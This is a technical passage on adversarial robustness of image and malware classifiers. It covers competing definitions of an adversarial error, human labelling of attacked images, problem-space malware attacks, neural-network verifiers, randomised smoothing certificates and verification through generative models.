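The definitions can disagree where there are no data. Suppose class A's inputs lie between 0 and 1 on a line, class B's lie between 3 and 4, and nothing occurs in between. The classifier switches from A to B at 1.5. An attacker who starts at 0.9 and can move by up to 1 can reach both 1.45 and 1.6.

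| Definition | x′ = 1.45, labelled A | x′ = 1.6, labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | No error | Error |
| Corrupted instance | No error | Error |
| Error region, if the true label changes at 2 | No error | Error |
| Error region, if the true label changes at 1.4 | Error | No error |
| Error region, if inputs between 1 and 3 have no true label | Undefined | Undefined |

Moving the true boundary from 2 to 1.4 does not change the label of any input that occurs, so we cannot determine which of the last three rows applies, however much data we collect from this distribution.

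If the true boundary is at 1.4, the classifier is wrong at 1.45 because the true class has changed but its prediction hasn't. The first two definitions miss such errors. Diochnos and colleagues show how much this can matter, using rules that label a string of random bits positive if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks five bits and the learned rule checks those five and 45 others. The learned rule is right about 97% of the time. An attacker has to flip 25 bits on average to change its prediction. But setting the first five bits to 1, which takes 2.5 flips on average, makes the string truly positive while the classifier still labels it negative. Counting only changes of prediction therefore makes the classifier look ten times as robust as it is. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) considers large changes to images that leave the model's label the same, and calls it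 an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to them.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three under which every successful attack causes a misclassification. A perfect classifier has no risk under this definition, whereas the other two can count an error when that classifier correctly changes its output because the true class has changed. However, the error-region definition requires a true label at every input, and there may not be one in an unsupported region. For images, researchers usually rely on human perception to decide the true label.

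### What people see in attacked photographs

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-10 network that tops RobustBench. They took the 2,629 test images that the network mislabelled under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 each labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later labelled the unaltered versions too.

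On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44%. The estimate that people misclassify roughly 10% of attacked images assumes that they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, which would make their average accuracy on the whole test set 90.46%. The attack did not cause all of their mistakes, because their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they also misread more than a tenth of the originals. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and the network had mislabelled 632 of them before any attack.

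Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. They call 39% of the invalid images deceptive, because most raters gave the same wrong label as the network. In one of these, the attack had turned a horse into what looked like another animal. The other invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

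| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid images raises both scores by about six points. Those images therefore explain much of why people score below 100%, but not the gap between people and the network, which hardly changes. The comparison also favours people, because the attack optimised the images to fool the network, not people.

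The corrected score for the network may be too high. AutoAttack returns one altered image for each original, but the network fails if it mislabels any image in the perturbation set that still clearly shows the original class. Where the returned image is invalid, the same set may contain another that is a valid error. If the network mislabels the original itself, that already counts as an error. The study found valid errors for 1,902 of the 10,000 images, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 80.98% if only valid errors count. A new attack restricted to recognisable images could show how many of the 727 would still fail.

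Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted scaling laws, which predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data. With unlimited data of perfect quality, the predicted accuracy levels off at about 90%, close to the human estimate. They take this as a sign that invalid images set the limit. But the agreement could be a coincidence, because the human estimate depends on images made to fool one network, and attacks on a better network would produce different images.

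Invalid images are probably a smaller problem for less robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that attacked images fool people more easily if the attacked network was robust. A robust network responds less to faint patterns that people cannot see, so an attack has to change something visible. If invalid images do become more common as networks improve, the benchmark increasingly understates robustness.

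Fort reports something similar for the defence discussed in the note on implementation errors. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two images attacked within 8/255 and a short list of classes to choose from. Most people, like the model, saw a road in the attacked image of a house and a mountain in the attacked image of the sea. This is weak evidence because it rests on two selected images and an audience of unstated size, the short list may have steered the answers, and Fort had helped design the defence. Fort writes that such cases were not infrequent but gives no count.

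An image can be visibly changed and still keep its correct label. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric masks, which had fooled several models. Their average accuracy was above 93% at every level of difficulty. The photographs came from ten visually distinct classes, with 25 images per level.

### Noticing a change is not losing the label

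Attacks that recolour or redraw an image have no limit on pixel changes to keep the original label correct, so the evaluator has to check the label another way. *SCOOTER* sets three conditions for such an adversarial example: people would most often give the altered image the same label as the original, the model gives it a different label, and people rate the two images about equally likely to be real.

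The study tested the third condition. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 attacked photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The attacks, three based on colour and three on diffusion models, targeted an adversarially trained ImageNet network. The researchers required the average ratings of real and attacked images to be within 0.2 of each other. None of the six attacks met this requirement. The smallest gap was 1.1 points, for an attack that fooled the network on only 8% of images. The most successful attack fooled the network on 92% of images and had the largest gap, 2.7 points.

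These results show that people notice the changes, but not that the original label no longer applies. A lizard with an unnatural red tint is still a lizard, and a network that classifies it as something else is wrong. The original label is more doubtful for the attack that produced almost entirely new images, only loosely based on the originals. To decide those cases, researchers would need to ask participants what each image shows.

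Automatic measures are a poor substitute for people when judging how noticeable an attack is. A combined score from eight standard measures of image quality gave the best rank to the attack that people noticed most. GPT-4o detected most images from five of the six attacks, but gave a negative rating to only 29% of images from the attack that people found hardest to spot.

### Test images that change class

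Software engineers face the same problem when they use programs to generate test inputs for classifiers. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) calls an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. It describes earlier work by Dola and colleagues, who found that programs that alter pixels can generate invalid inputs, which distort measures of how thorough a test is. To judge validity automatically, they trained an autoencoder on the classifier's training data and rejected any image it reconstructed poorly.

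Riccio and Tonella compared such automatic judgements with those of 220 people. Five generators altered pictures of a "5" or a pizza until a classifier changed its label, and two people judged each result. The table shows four of the 14 combinations of generator and dataset. The last two columns leave out images on which the two people disagreed.

| Generator and dataset | Valid according to Dola and colleagues' method | Valid according to people | Valid images that kept their label |
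|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz (adds pixel noise), MNIST | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepJanus (redraws the digit's outline), SVHN | 0% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad (alters a generative model's code for an image), SVHN | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 100% | 60% | 83% |

Sinvad reported 100 errors on house numbers. Both people who looked at the images saw a digit in 67 of them, but they still saw a "5" in only about six. In most of the others, the generator had turned the "5" into another digit, so the classifier may have been right to change its label.

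The first two rows show that an input can have a true label even when it is far from the training data, so low density is not a good reason to discard an error. MNIST digits have black backgrounds, so a digit with noise around it is unlike anything in the training data, yet people can read it easily. The automatic method also made the opposite mistake by accepting all of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, including jumbles of familiar textures that had no true label because people saw no real object in them.

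### Inputs that must be real objects

Whether a program is malware depends on what it does, not on human perception, so c(x′) = c(x) for every variant that still does its damage. However, a program with the altered features may not exist.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, where the classifier works, from the problem space, which contains the objects themselves. A function φ turns each object into a list of features. For software it usually has no inverse, so an attacker who has found an evading list of features may have no way to build a program that matches it. The negative file size in Šrndić and Laskov's PDF attack is an example. An attack on real objects has to meet four kinds of constraint:

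- It can use only changes that the attacker is able to make, such as adding code without removing any.
- The object must keep its function, which the attacker can check by running tests.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive ordinary processing, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that meets these constraints by transplanting code between Android apps. The transplanted code also adds features the attacker did not choose, which the paper calls side-effect features, so the app's features do not change exactly as the gradient indicated. In experiments on a dataset of 170,000 apps, the attack still evaded both a well-known malware detector and a version hardened against attacks. Producing an evasive app took a few minutes on average.

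Impossible inputs could still be useful for training. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) examined this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* by training classifiers on unrealistic attacks and testing them against realistic ones. A realistic example of network traffic must satisfy constraints, such as that the total number of bytes equals the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Projected gradient descent changes each figure separately, and none of its examples satisfied the constraints. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack for one dataset from each task.

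| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, with words replaced by synonyms | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Traffic from infected computers | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to where the attacks move inputs. For traffic, both attacks moved inputs in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97) and relied most on the same feature, the bytes sent from one port. For malware, the similarity was only 0.39, and generating four times as many unrealistic examples made no difference. Differences in setup may also explain part of the result. The traffic detector was a neural network that trained on fresh attacks throughout, while the malware detector was a random forest retrained once on attacks computed against a separate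 neural network.

The realistic malware attack also moved inputs much further than projected gradient descent did. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the distance each attack moved an input by the distance to the nearest correctly classified harmless file. The average ratio was 42 for the realistic attack and 0.02 for projected gradient descent. A limit on distance in feature space, like those used for images, would exclude most of the realistic attack's results while allowing feature lists that no program has, so measured robustness could be too high or too low. Pierazzi and colleagues likewise argue that such limits matter less for attacks on real objects.

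### Does a negligible probability make an error negligible?

It is tempting to dismiss errors far from the data because inputs there almost never occur. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, use this argument in a proof. Their method is for datasets in which some classes have few examples. During training, it penalises attacks that move an image's internal features away from the surface where that class's features normally lie. The proof splits the robust risk, which is the average loss under the worst allowed change, into two parts:

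R_robust = R_on + R_off.

R_off comes from attacks that end far from the surface. Natural inputs hardly ever fall there, so Xian and colleagues conclude that R_off is at most ρ·ℓ_max, where ρ is a very small number and ℓ_max is the largest possible loss.

This step treats two different probabilities as the same. The average runs over original inputs, which do come from the data distribution, but the attack then determines where each one ends up. R_off therefore depends on the share of originals that have a harmful point off the surface within reach, which can be 100% even if no natural input ever falls off it. Xian and colleagues' own measurements show attacks drifting off the surface, especially for rare classes.

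The resulting bound can fail, as a small example shows. Let the loss be 0 on the surface, and let every original have a point within reach where the loss is 1 and the distance from the surface is also 1. The robust risk is then 1. In training, the attack maximizes the loss minus λ times the distance from the surface. With λ = 10, the point off the surface scores 1 − 10 = −9 and points on it score 0, so the attack stays on the surface and the objective is 0. According to the theorem, the robust risk exceeds the objective by at most an amount proportional to 1/λ, but here the difference remains 1 however large λ becomes. The proof adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, so its inequality holds for a different objective from the one used in training. The method may still work, since Xian and colleagues tested it with ordinary attacks without the penalty. On a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal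 classes, the penalty alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.9% to 27.6%.

The probability argument is sound when nobody chooses the inputs. If a region has a natural probability of 10⁻¹² and a system receives ten million inputs a day, one will fall in that region about every 270 years. If a share a of the inputs comes from an attacker, the overall error rate is

(1 − a) · P(error | natural input) + a · P(error | attacker's input).

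Suppose one input in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time. The second term is then 0.00005, or 500 errors a day, whatever the region's natural probability.

Making errors rarer gives limited protection even against attacks that stay within the data distribution, as Gilmer and colleagues showed for spheres. Diochnos and colleagues prove a similar result for n-bit strings that are all equally likely. If a classifier mislabels 1% of them, an attacker can cause an error on half of all strings by changing about 1.17√n bits, which is 117 bits when n is 10,000. Photographs are not distributed like random bits, so these numbers do not carry over to image classifiers.

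### Who chooses the input

If the concern is accidents, errors should count in proportion to how often they will occur in use. That frequency depends on the inputs the system will receive, which can differ from the training distribution and may include images taken through dusty lenses or data from patients at a different hospital. A successful gradient attack shows that an error exists but gives almost no information about its frequency. For this purpose, the error rate on a large sample of realistic inputs is more informative than robust accuracy.

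A constrained attacker can submit only real objects, such as working programs or signs placed in front of a camera. An error counts if the attacker can make an object that triggers it and still serves their purpose. The four constraints of Pierazzi and colleagues can be used as a checklist for this. This criterion excludes feature lists that no object produces but includes objects far from the training data, however rarely they occur naturally. Their rarity is reassuring only if something prevents the attacker from submitting them.

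A free attacker can upload any array of pixel values, so they can use every point in the perturbation set. Whether a changed label is an error depends on what the label is supposed to describe. A photo-tagging service describes what a picture shows. If an altered picture of a horse now looks like a dog to everyone, "dog" is a correct tag, and the error-region definition gives the right answer. But a stop sign altered to look like a speed limit sign is still a stop sign, and driving through it is a mistake even if a human driver would have done the same. Here the corrupted-instance definition is right, and deceptive images should count as errors.

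A successful attack that ends in an unrecognisable image should count as an error only if the task has a correct answer for that image. A face-recognition lock should reject static, so opening for it is an error. A CIFAR-10 classifier has to choose one of ten classes, none of which is correct for static. An evaluator can report how often attacks on the classifier end in such images, but has no basis for scoring the labels as right or wrong.

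## What does a robustness certificate prove about regions without data?

A certificate covers every point in its set, whether or not there are training data nearby. A verifier works from the network's formula, which gives an output for every input, and does not use the data density p(x). An attack can stall where the score is flat and make a network look more robust than it is, but a certificate does not depend on an attack.

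Because a certificate covers every point within its radius, a single wrong point prevents certification even if no natural input will ever come near it. In the earlier linear example, the label changed 30 units away along the data axis but only 5.9 units away through coordinates in which the data were always zero, so no certificate for that classifier can have a radius above 5.9.

A certificate also proves only that the label stays the same throughout the certified set. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has a valid certificate of any size at every input. The classifier's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 10%, because a certificate counts only if the label is right for the test image. But nobody checks whether that label is right at the other points in the set.

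### Bounding every layer

Most verifiers use bound propagation. They start with the range of allowed inputs and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and a margin for the correct class of

m = 1.5 − a − b.

Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the verifier computes a lower bound of −0.5 for m and cannot certify the label. But one of them is always zero, so the true minimum of m is 0.5. The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the input range at zero, a method called branch and bound. On each half, one neuron is zero throughout and the bound rises to 0.5, which proves the label for the whole range.

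*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier α,β-CROWN placed first among 13 tools in this year's main competition. α,β-CROWN bounds neurons with linear functions instead of constants, tunes those bounds by gradient ascent, and then uses branch and bound to split the problem into cases. Each split adds cases, and a large network can still exhaust the time limit. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) attributes many inconclusive results to loose bounds. Its method reduces the number of cases by using the output condition to rule out parts of the input set.

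If the verifier returns a counterexample, the error is real. But the input may be one that never occurs, and the verifier cannot check for this.

Many verifiers use exact arithmetic, while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. Their certificates are therefore proofs about an idealised version of the network, which can give different results from the real one for points very close to the boundary. This matters only when the margin is tiny. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, this could make two contradictory answers both count as correct, since a property may hold on the original set and fail on the slightly larger one. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input.

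### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs no bounds on individual neurons, so it works with networks of any size. It turns a base classifier f into a new classifier S, which labels an input by a vote over noisy copies:

S(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise η is drawn independently for every pixel value, with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for this vote. If the winning class has a probability of at least p_A, which must be above one half, then S gives the same label to every input within a Euclidean distance of

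R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.326 = 0.58.

1. At most 1% of the noisy copies of x get a different label. Nothing else is known about f.
2. An attacker moves x by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The attacker benefits most if the mislabelled 1% lies where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original one. That ratio of densities grows steadily in the direction of δ, so the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with everything beyond it mislabelled.
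3. For that region to hold 1% of the original cloud, its boundary must lie 2.326σ from x. After the move, it lies only 2.326σ − ‖δ‖ from the new centre.
4. The original class keeps more than half the votes as long as the new centre has not reached the boundary, so the label is safe if ‖δ‖ is below 2.326σ.

In this worst case, a move of 0.3 would lower the winning class's vote from 99% to about 87%. The guarantee can't be improved without more information about f, because f might be that flat-boundary classifier.

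Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence bound on p_A. They cap the chance of a wrong certificate at 0.1% per input, which allows up to ten wrong certificates on average in a test set of 10,000. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

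| Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 |
| 0.99993 (all 100,000 copies agree) | 0.95 |

The last row gives the largest possible radius for this number of samples. Even a classifier that gives every input the same label gets a radius of only 0.95, and ten times as many samples would raise it to about 1.09. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows moves of up to 1.74. A ball of radius 0.58 includes all changes of up to about 2.7/255 per value, so a certificate of that size does not cover all the changes the usual benchmark allows.

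### Where the votes come from

The votes behind a certificate come from much further away than the certified points. The length of the noise is about σ√d, where d is the number of pixel values. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, that is

0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9,

or about 24 times the certified radius of 0.58. The length hardly varies, with a standard deviation of only 0.18. A distance of 13.9 is more than half the average distance between two images of pure static. Almost every noisy copy also contains values below 0 or above 1, which no image file can hold.

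The certificate for points close to a photograph thus depends entirely on how the base classifier labels inputs that are nothing like photographs. Suppose f mislabelled every image within a distance of 12 from x, including x itself, but labelled the noisy copies correctly. Almost no copies fall within that distance, so S would lose almost no votes and would still receive its certificate. The proof applies only to S, so someone who deployed f without the vote would have no protection.

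Cohen and colleagues note that natural images and noisy ones have "virtually disjoint support" when σ is moderately high. A classifier trained only on clean images therefore has no training examples like the noisy inputs that determine its certificates, and it may label them inconsistently. If it does, p_A is low and the procedure returns a small radius or abstains, so the lack of data reduces coverage but doesn't make any certificate false. Cohen and colleagues address this by training f on noisy copies of the images, with the same σ. This supplies labelled examples where the natural distribution has none, and reusing the original photograph's label is reasonable as long as the picture is still recognisable under the noise.

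More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image. Cohen and colleagues obtained the following results on ImageNet, using the best σ for each radius.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 and 19% at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

In use, the vote has to use fewer copies than the 100,000 needed for certification, so an attacker may be able to make the system abstain. Near the edge of the certified ball, the original class may have barely more than half the votes. The ideal classifier S still gives the right label there, but a vote over 100 copies may be too close to call, in which case the system abstains. Even without an attack, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

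### Treating thin directions separately

A certified ball extends equally far in every direction, although the data do not. Pfrommer and colleagues changed the classifier so that the certified set could be much longer in the directions where images barely vary. Their projected smoothing first reduces an image to its p largest principal components, then adds the noise to those p numbers, rebuilds the image and classifies it. With the p component directions as the columns of a matrix U, the certified set around an image is

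{ x + δ : ‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R }.

The certified region is a cylinder. It allows changes of length up to R along the retained components and changes as large as the pixel range permits in the discarded directions. For CIFAR-10, Pfrommer and colleagues kept 450 components and discarded the other 2,622. The proof for the discarded directions is trivial, because changes in those directions don't affect the classifier's input.

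Ordinary networks are vulnerable in these directions. When Pfrommer and colleagues restricted projected gradient descent to the components that hold the last 1% of CIFAR-10's variance, the attack still succeeded about as often as an unrestricted one, though it needed an ε about four times as large. People could still easily recognise the images. Projected smoothing makes this attack impossible and slightly lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, from 87.8% with standard smoothing to 85.8%.

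Pfrommer and colleagues measure the benefit by volume. The median certified region on CIFAR-10 fills at least 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ of the space of possible images, compared with 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ for standard smoothing. That is a gain of 10¹²⁰², but in 3,072 dimensions a ball gains as much volume when it becomes about 2.5 times as wide. All of the gain is in the discarded directions. The certified radii along the retained components were similar for both methods, so an attacker who can use those components faces about the same limit as under standard smoothing.

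Measuring robustness by certified volume also counts every certified point as an advantage, which is right only if the true class is the same throughout the region. The discarded components mostly hold fine detail, so someone could perhaps draw a different object in fine, high-contrast lines that a person would see but that provably would not change this classifier's prediction.

### Proven constancy where the class changes

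*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can happen with an existing certified network. The network classified MNIST digits, and its designers had proved that it would give 87% of test images their test-set labels under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. That limit is large enough for an attacker to reduce the contrast between a white stroke and a black background from 1 to 0.2.

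Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within the limit that would make people see a different digit. Their program took a digit, searched the training images of other digits for the closest match after small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

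At the 0.4 limit, the program succeeded on 37% of 100 images and the hand-made changes on 88%. The certified network gave the original test label to 96% of the program's images, as expected from its certificate. However, it agreed with people on only 63% of the program's images and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof is mathematically correct, but the assumption that the original label still applies everywhere in the certified set is false. The corrupted-instance definition of an error makes the same assumption.

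Training for robustness seems to have made this problem worse. At a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network's labels matched people's on 33% of the images that had changed class, while an adversarially trained network's labels matched on none. The samples are small, but agreement also fell steadily as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against larger changes.

Test accuracy does not reveal the problem because the altered digits are missing from the data. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large version of the dataset might not contain the altered ones. A network can therefore learn to keep the same label across regions where people would see a different digit, and this causes no errors on the training or test images. The number of bright pixels is one simple feature that allows this. It is a poor predictor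 of an "8" in general, but it is fairly predictive within MNIST, and small changes to the pixels hardly affect it.

A smaller limit helps only partly. Tramèr and colleagues describe an ImageNet example in which a change of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is invisible. A classifier certified at that radius would have to give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch, but with a smaller certified radius, the noise might change the label. They also prove that a distance measure without this defect would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image by finding the nearest labelled example.

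The certified radii commonly used for photographs are probably too small for this to matter much. A perturbation within a radius of 0.58 rarely changes what a CIFAR-10 picture shows, and the largest ImageNet radius in Cohen and colleagues' table is 3.0. The problem would grow if researchers certified much larger sets.

### Placing a generator before the network

Instead of certifying all points within some distance, a verifier could consider only plausible inputs. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, did this with a generative model. They trained a variational autoencoder, whose decoder D turns a few latent numbers into an image, and connected D to the input of the network N under test. The original task was to prove that

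for every input x, N(x) satisfies the property.

With the decoder it becomes

for every z in [−c, c]^k, N(D(z)) satisfies the property,

where z holds the k latent numbers. Since D and N together form one network, existing tools can analyse the combination without modification.

The first test used a small classifier for Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures and 20 properties that should hold for every image. For example, if the network labels an image a sneaker, it must score "sandal" higher than "shirt". Toledo and colleagues checked the properties with four gradient attacks, which search for violations, and three verifiers. They ran each of these seven tools five times per property, for a total of 100 runs per tool, with latent values between −3 and 3.

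| | Network alone | With the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found by projected gradient descent | 85 | 71 |
| Violations found by DeepFool, another attack | 74 | 56 |
| Median similarity of counterexamples to the data | Under 0.1 | Above 0.6 |
| Proofs completed by nnenum, a verifier | 0 | 25 |

Without the decoder, the attacks produced counterexamples that looked like random noise, whereas many of those produced with it resembled boots, trousers or sandals. Yet the decoder reduced the number of violations found by projected gradient descent only from 85 to 71, so most of the failures were not confined to meaningless inputs and also occurred on images that looked roughly like clothes.

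Toledo and colleagues computed each image's similarity score by passing it through a second, larger autoencoder and measuring how well the reconstruction matched the image. Counterexamples from the decoder tended to score higher than real test images. The researchers take this as a sign that the counterexamples come from the data distribution, but the scores may also be higher because autoencoders are good at reconstructing the smooth images that other autoencoders produce.

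The 25 proofs are the most interesting result for certification, because no verifier could prove any of the properties for the network alone. There were only 20 properties, so the 25 proofs must include repeated runs, and they could come from as few as five properties, each proved in every run. nnenum stopped with a floating-point error on many of the original problems but not on those with the decoder. This error may explain why it missed some violations on the original network, but it doesn't explain the proofs.

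The proofs also required a very simple decoder, with two latent numbers and 24 hidden neurons. Decoders often end in a sigmoid, which two of the three verifiers could not handle, so Toledo and colleagues replaced it with a rough straight-line approximation. Later tools are less restricted. For example, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) develops a method that starts with straight-line bounds on S-shaped functions and refines them.

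### The same controller under two generators

Toledo and colleagues' second test shows how much the results depend on the generator. The network, DroNet, steers a drone from camera images and estimates the probability of a collision. Each of ten properties required the drone not to turn sharply when that probability was in a given range. DroNet has over 475,000 neurons, too many for the verifiers, so Toledo and colleagues used only projected gradient descent, again with five runs per property.

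| Generator | Properties violated (of 10) | Violations found (of 50 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 |
| Variational autoencoder | 6 | 28 |
| Generative adversarial network | 2 | 9 |

A generative adversarial network is a generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The controller was the same in every row, but it appeared to break two rules with images from one generator and six with images from the other. The autoencoder's images were blurry, while the other generator's were sharper but had fewer recognisable road features, so neither is clearly the better model of what a drone sees.

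Some of the difference may come from the attack, because the gradient must now also pass through the generator, where it could vanish or become misleading. A verifier would remove this doubt, but the result would still depend on the choice of generator.

The result also depends on the size of the latent box. For one of the clothing decoders, Toledo and colleagues found 25 violations with latent values between −0.25 and 0.25, and 95 with values between −1.25 and 1.25. The usual rule of including three standard deviations works well in two dimensions, where the box contains 99.5% of the generator's output. But both drone generators had 512 latent dimensions, and a box from −3 to 3 would contain only 25% of their output, because most draws have at least one value outside it. Its corners would be about three times as far from the centre as a typical draw. A proof over this box would therefore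 miss most of what the generator normally produces and include latent points that had almost no weight in its training.

### Choosing inputs by density

A decoder determines which images are possible but does not directly give their density. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, used a flow model instead, which transforms latent points into images by a reversible function. Because each image corresponds to exactly one latent point, the model can calculate the image's density from the density of that point and the amount by which the function stretches space there. Abu Zaid and colleagues designed their flow to stretch space equally everywhere. The images with the highest density then correspond exactly to the latent points with the highest density. With a suitable latent distribution, those points form the set

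{ z : |z₁| + … + |z_k| ≤ r },

which has flat sides that a verifier can handle. The user chooses a share of the distribution, such as the densest 1%, and calculates r from it.

Abu Zaid and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. They checked whether the classifier is confident whenever it labels an image a "7". The verifier's counterexample was noise without the flow and resembled a digit with it. They also proved that the classifier labels the flow's zeros correctly, but only for part of the densest 1%.

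Even the densest 1% can contain points with extremely unlikely latent values. If each of the 100 latent numbers follows a Laplace distribution with an average absolute value of 1, the densest 1% consists of the points whose absolute values sum to at most r, which is about 78. This set includes a point where one latent number is 78 and the other 99 are zero, although the chance of a given latent number reaching that size is about 10⁻³⁴. Abu Zaid and colleagues found that solvers tend to pick such extreme points, and that the resulting images are often unlike the training data. They reduced the problem by using a latent distribution concentrated closer to the centre, but still describe choosing density sets as an open challenge.

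### Requiring robustness for most draws

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, avoid the strange corners by drawing latent points at random. They call a classifier C globally robust with respect to a generator G_c for class c if

P( C(G_c(z′)) = c for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where z is a random latent point. A proof has to cover every point near each draw, but a share δ of the draws may fail. This allowance is necessary because generators make mistakes. When five people looked at 100 generated digits, they correctly identified 96, so a classifier should not have to do better than that.

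A full check would have taken too long with the tools of 2019. Estimating the probability to within about one percentage point takes 10,000 draws, and each draw needed a proof that took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes. At one minute per proof, checking one classifier would take about a week. Fijalkow and Gupta searched for violations instead, and found some in less than a minute.

Newer methods need less computation because they replace some of the proofs with estimates. *GREAT Score* (2023) averages a robustness score over generated images and proves how many images the average needs for a given accuracy. Its formula gives about 32,000 for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) estimates the risk of failure carefully for some generated inputs and predicts it for the rest from the classifier's margin. Both methods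 give statistical results about the generator's output, so they can miss classifier errors that are rare among the generated images.

Choosing a much smaller set also keeps the proof manageable. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) checks the images generated along a line between two latent points, such as a face turning from one side to the other. The method can show that a baldness classifier gives the same answer throughout the turn.

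### What the generator leaves out

All these guarantees apply only to the images that a generator produces, and the generator has learned from a finite sample. Suppose one road photograph in 10,000 shows a flooded road. A training set of 10,000 photographs has a 37% chance of containing none, and a generator trained on such a set may never produce one. A proof over its output would then not cover flooded roads. Density estimates are least reliable in such thinly sampled regions, so the generator cannot be relied on to identify what its training data missed.

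The choice of generator does not always matter as much as it did for the drone. Fijalkow and Gupta trained two generators by the same procedure on separate sets of about 17,000 images per digit, and all the classifiers tested had nearly the same accuracy on both. Changing the kinds of images in the generator's training data made a clear difference. One small classifier scored 99.79% on the ordinary test set, 98.89% on digits from a standard generator, and 92.82% on digits from a generator also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted images. Agreement between two generators is therefore weak evidence that either covers everything that matters, since both can have the same gaps.

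Restricting the proof to plausible images also removes most protection against attackers. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary attacks leave the data surface at nearly a right angle, so the images they produce generally lie outside a generator's range. A network could satisfy a property on every generated image and still fail when someone changes one of them imperceptibly. A verifier could cover such changes by checking N(D(z) + η) for every latent point z in the chosen set and every pixel change η up to a limit. The proof would then cover some inputs that never occur naturally, but only those close to plausible ones, and it would be harder than a proof for generated images alone or for pixel changes to a single image.

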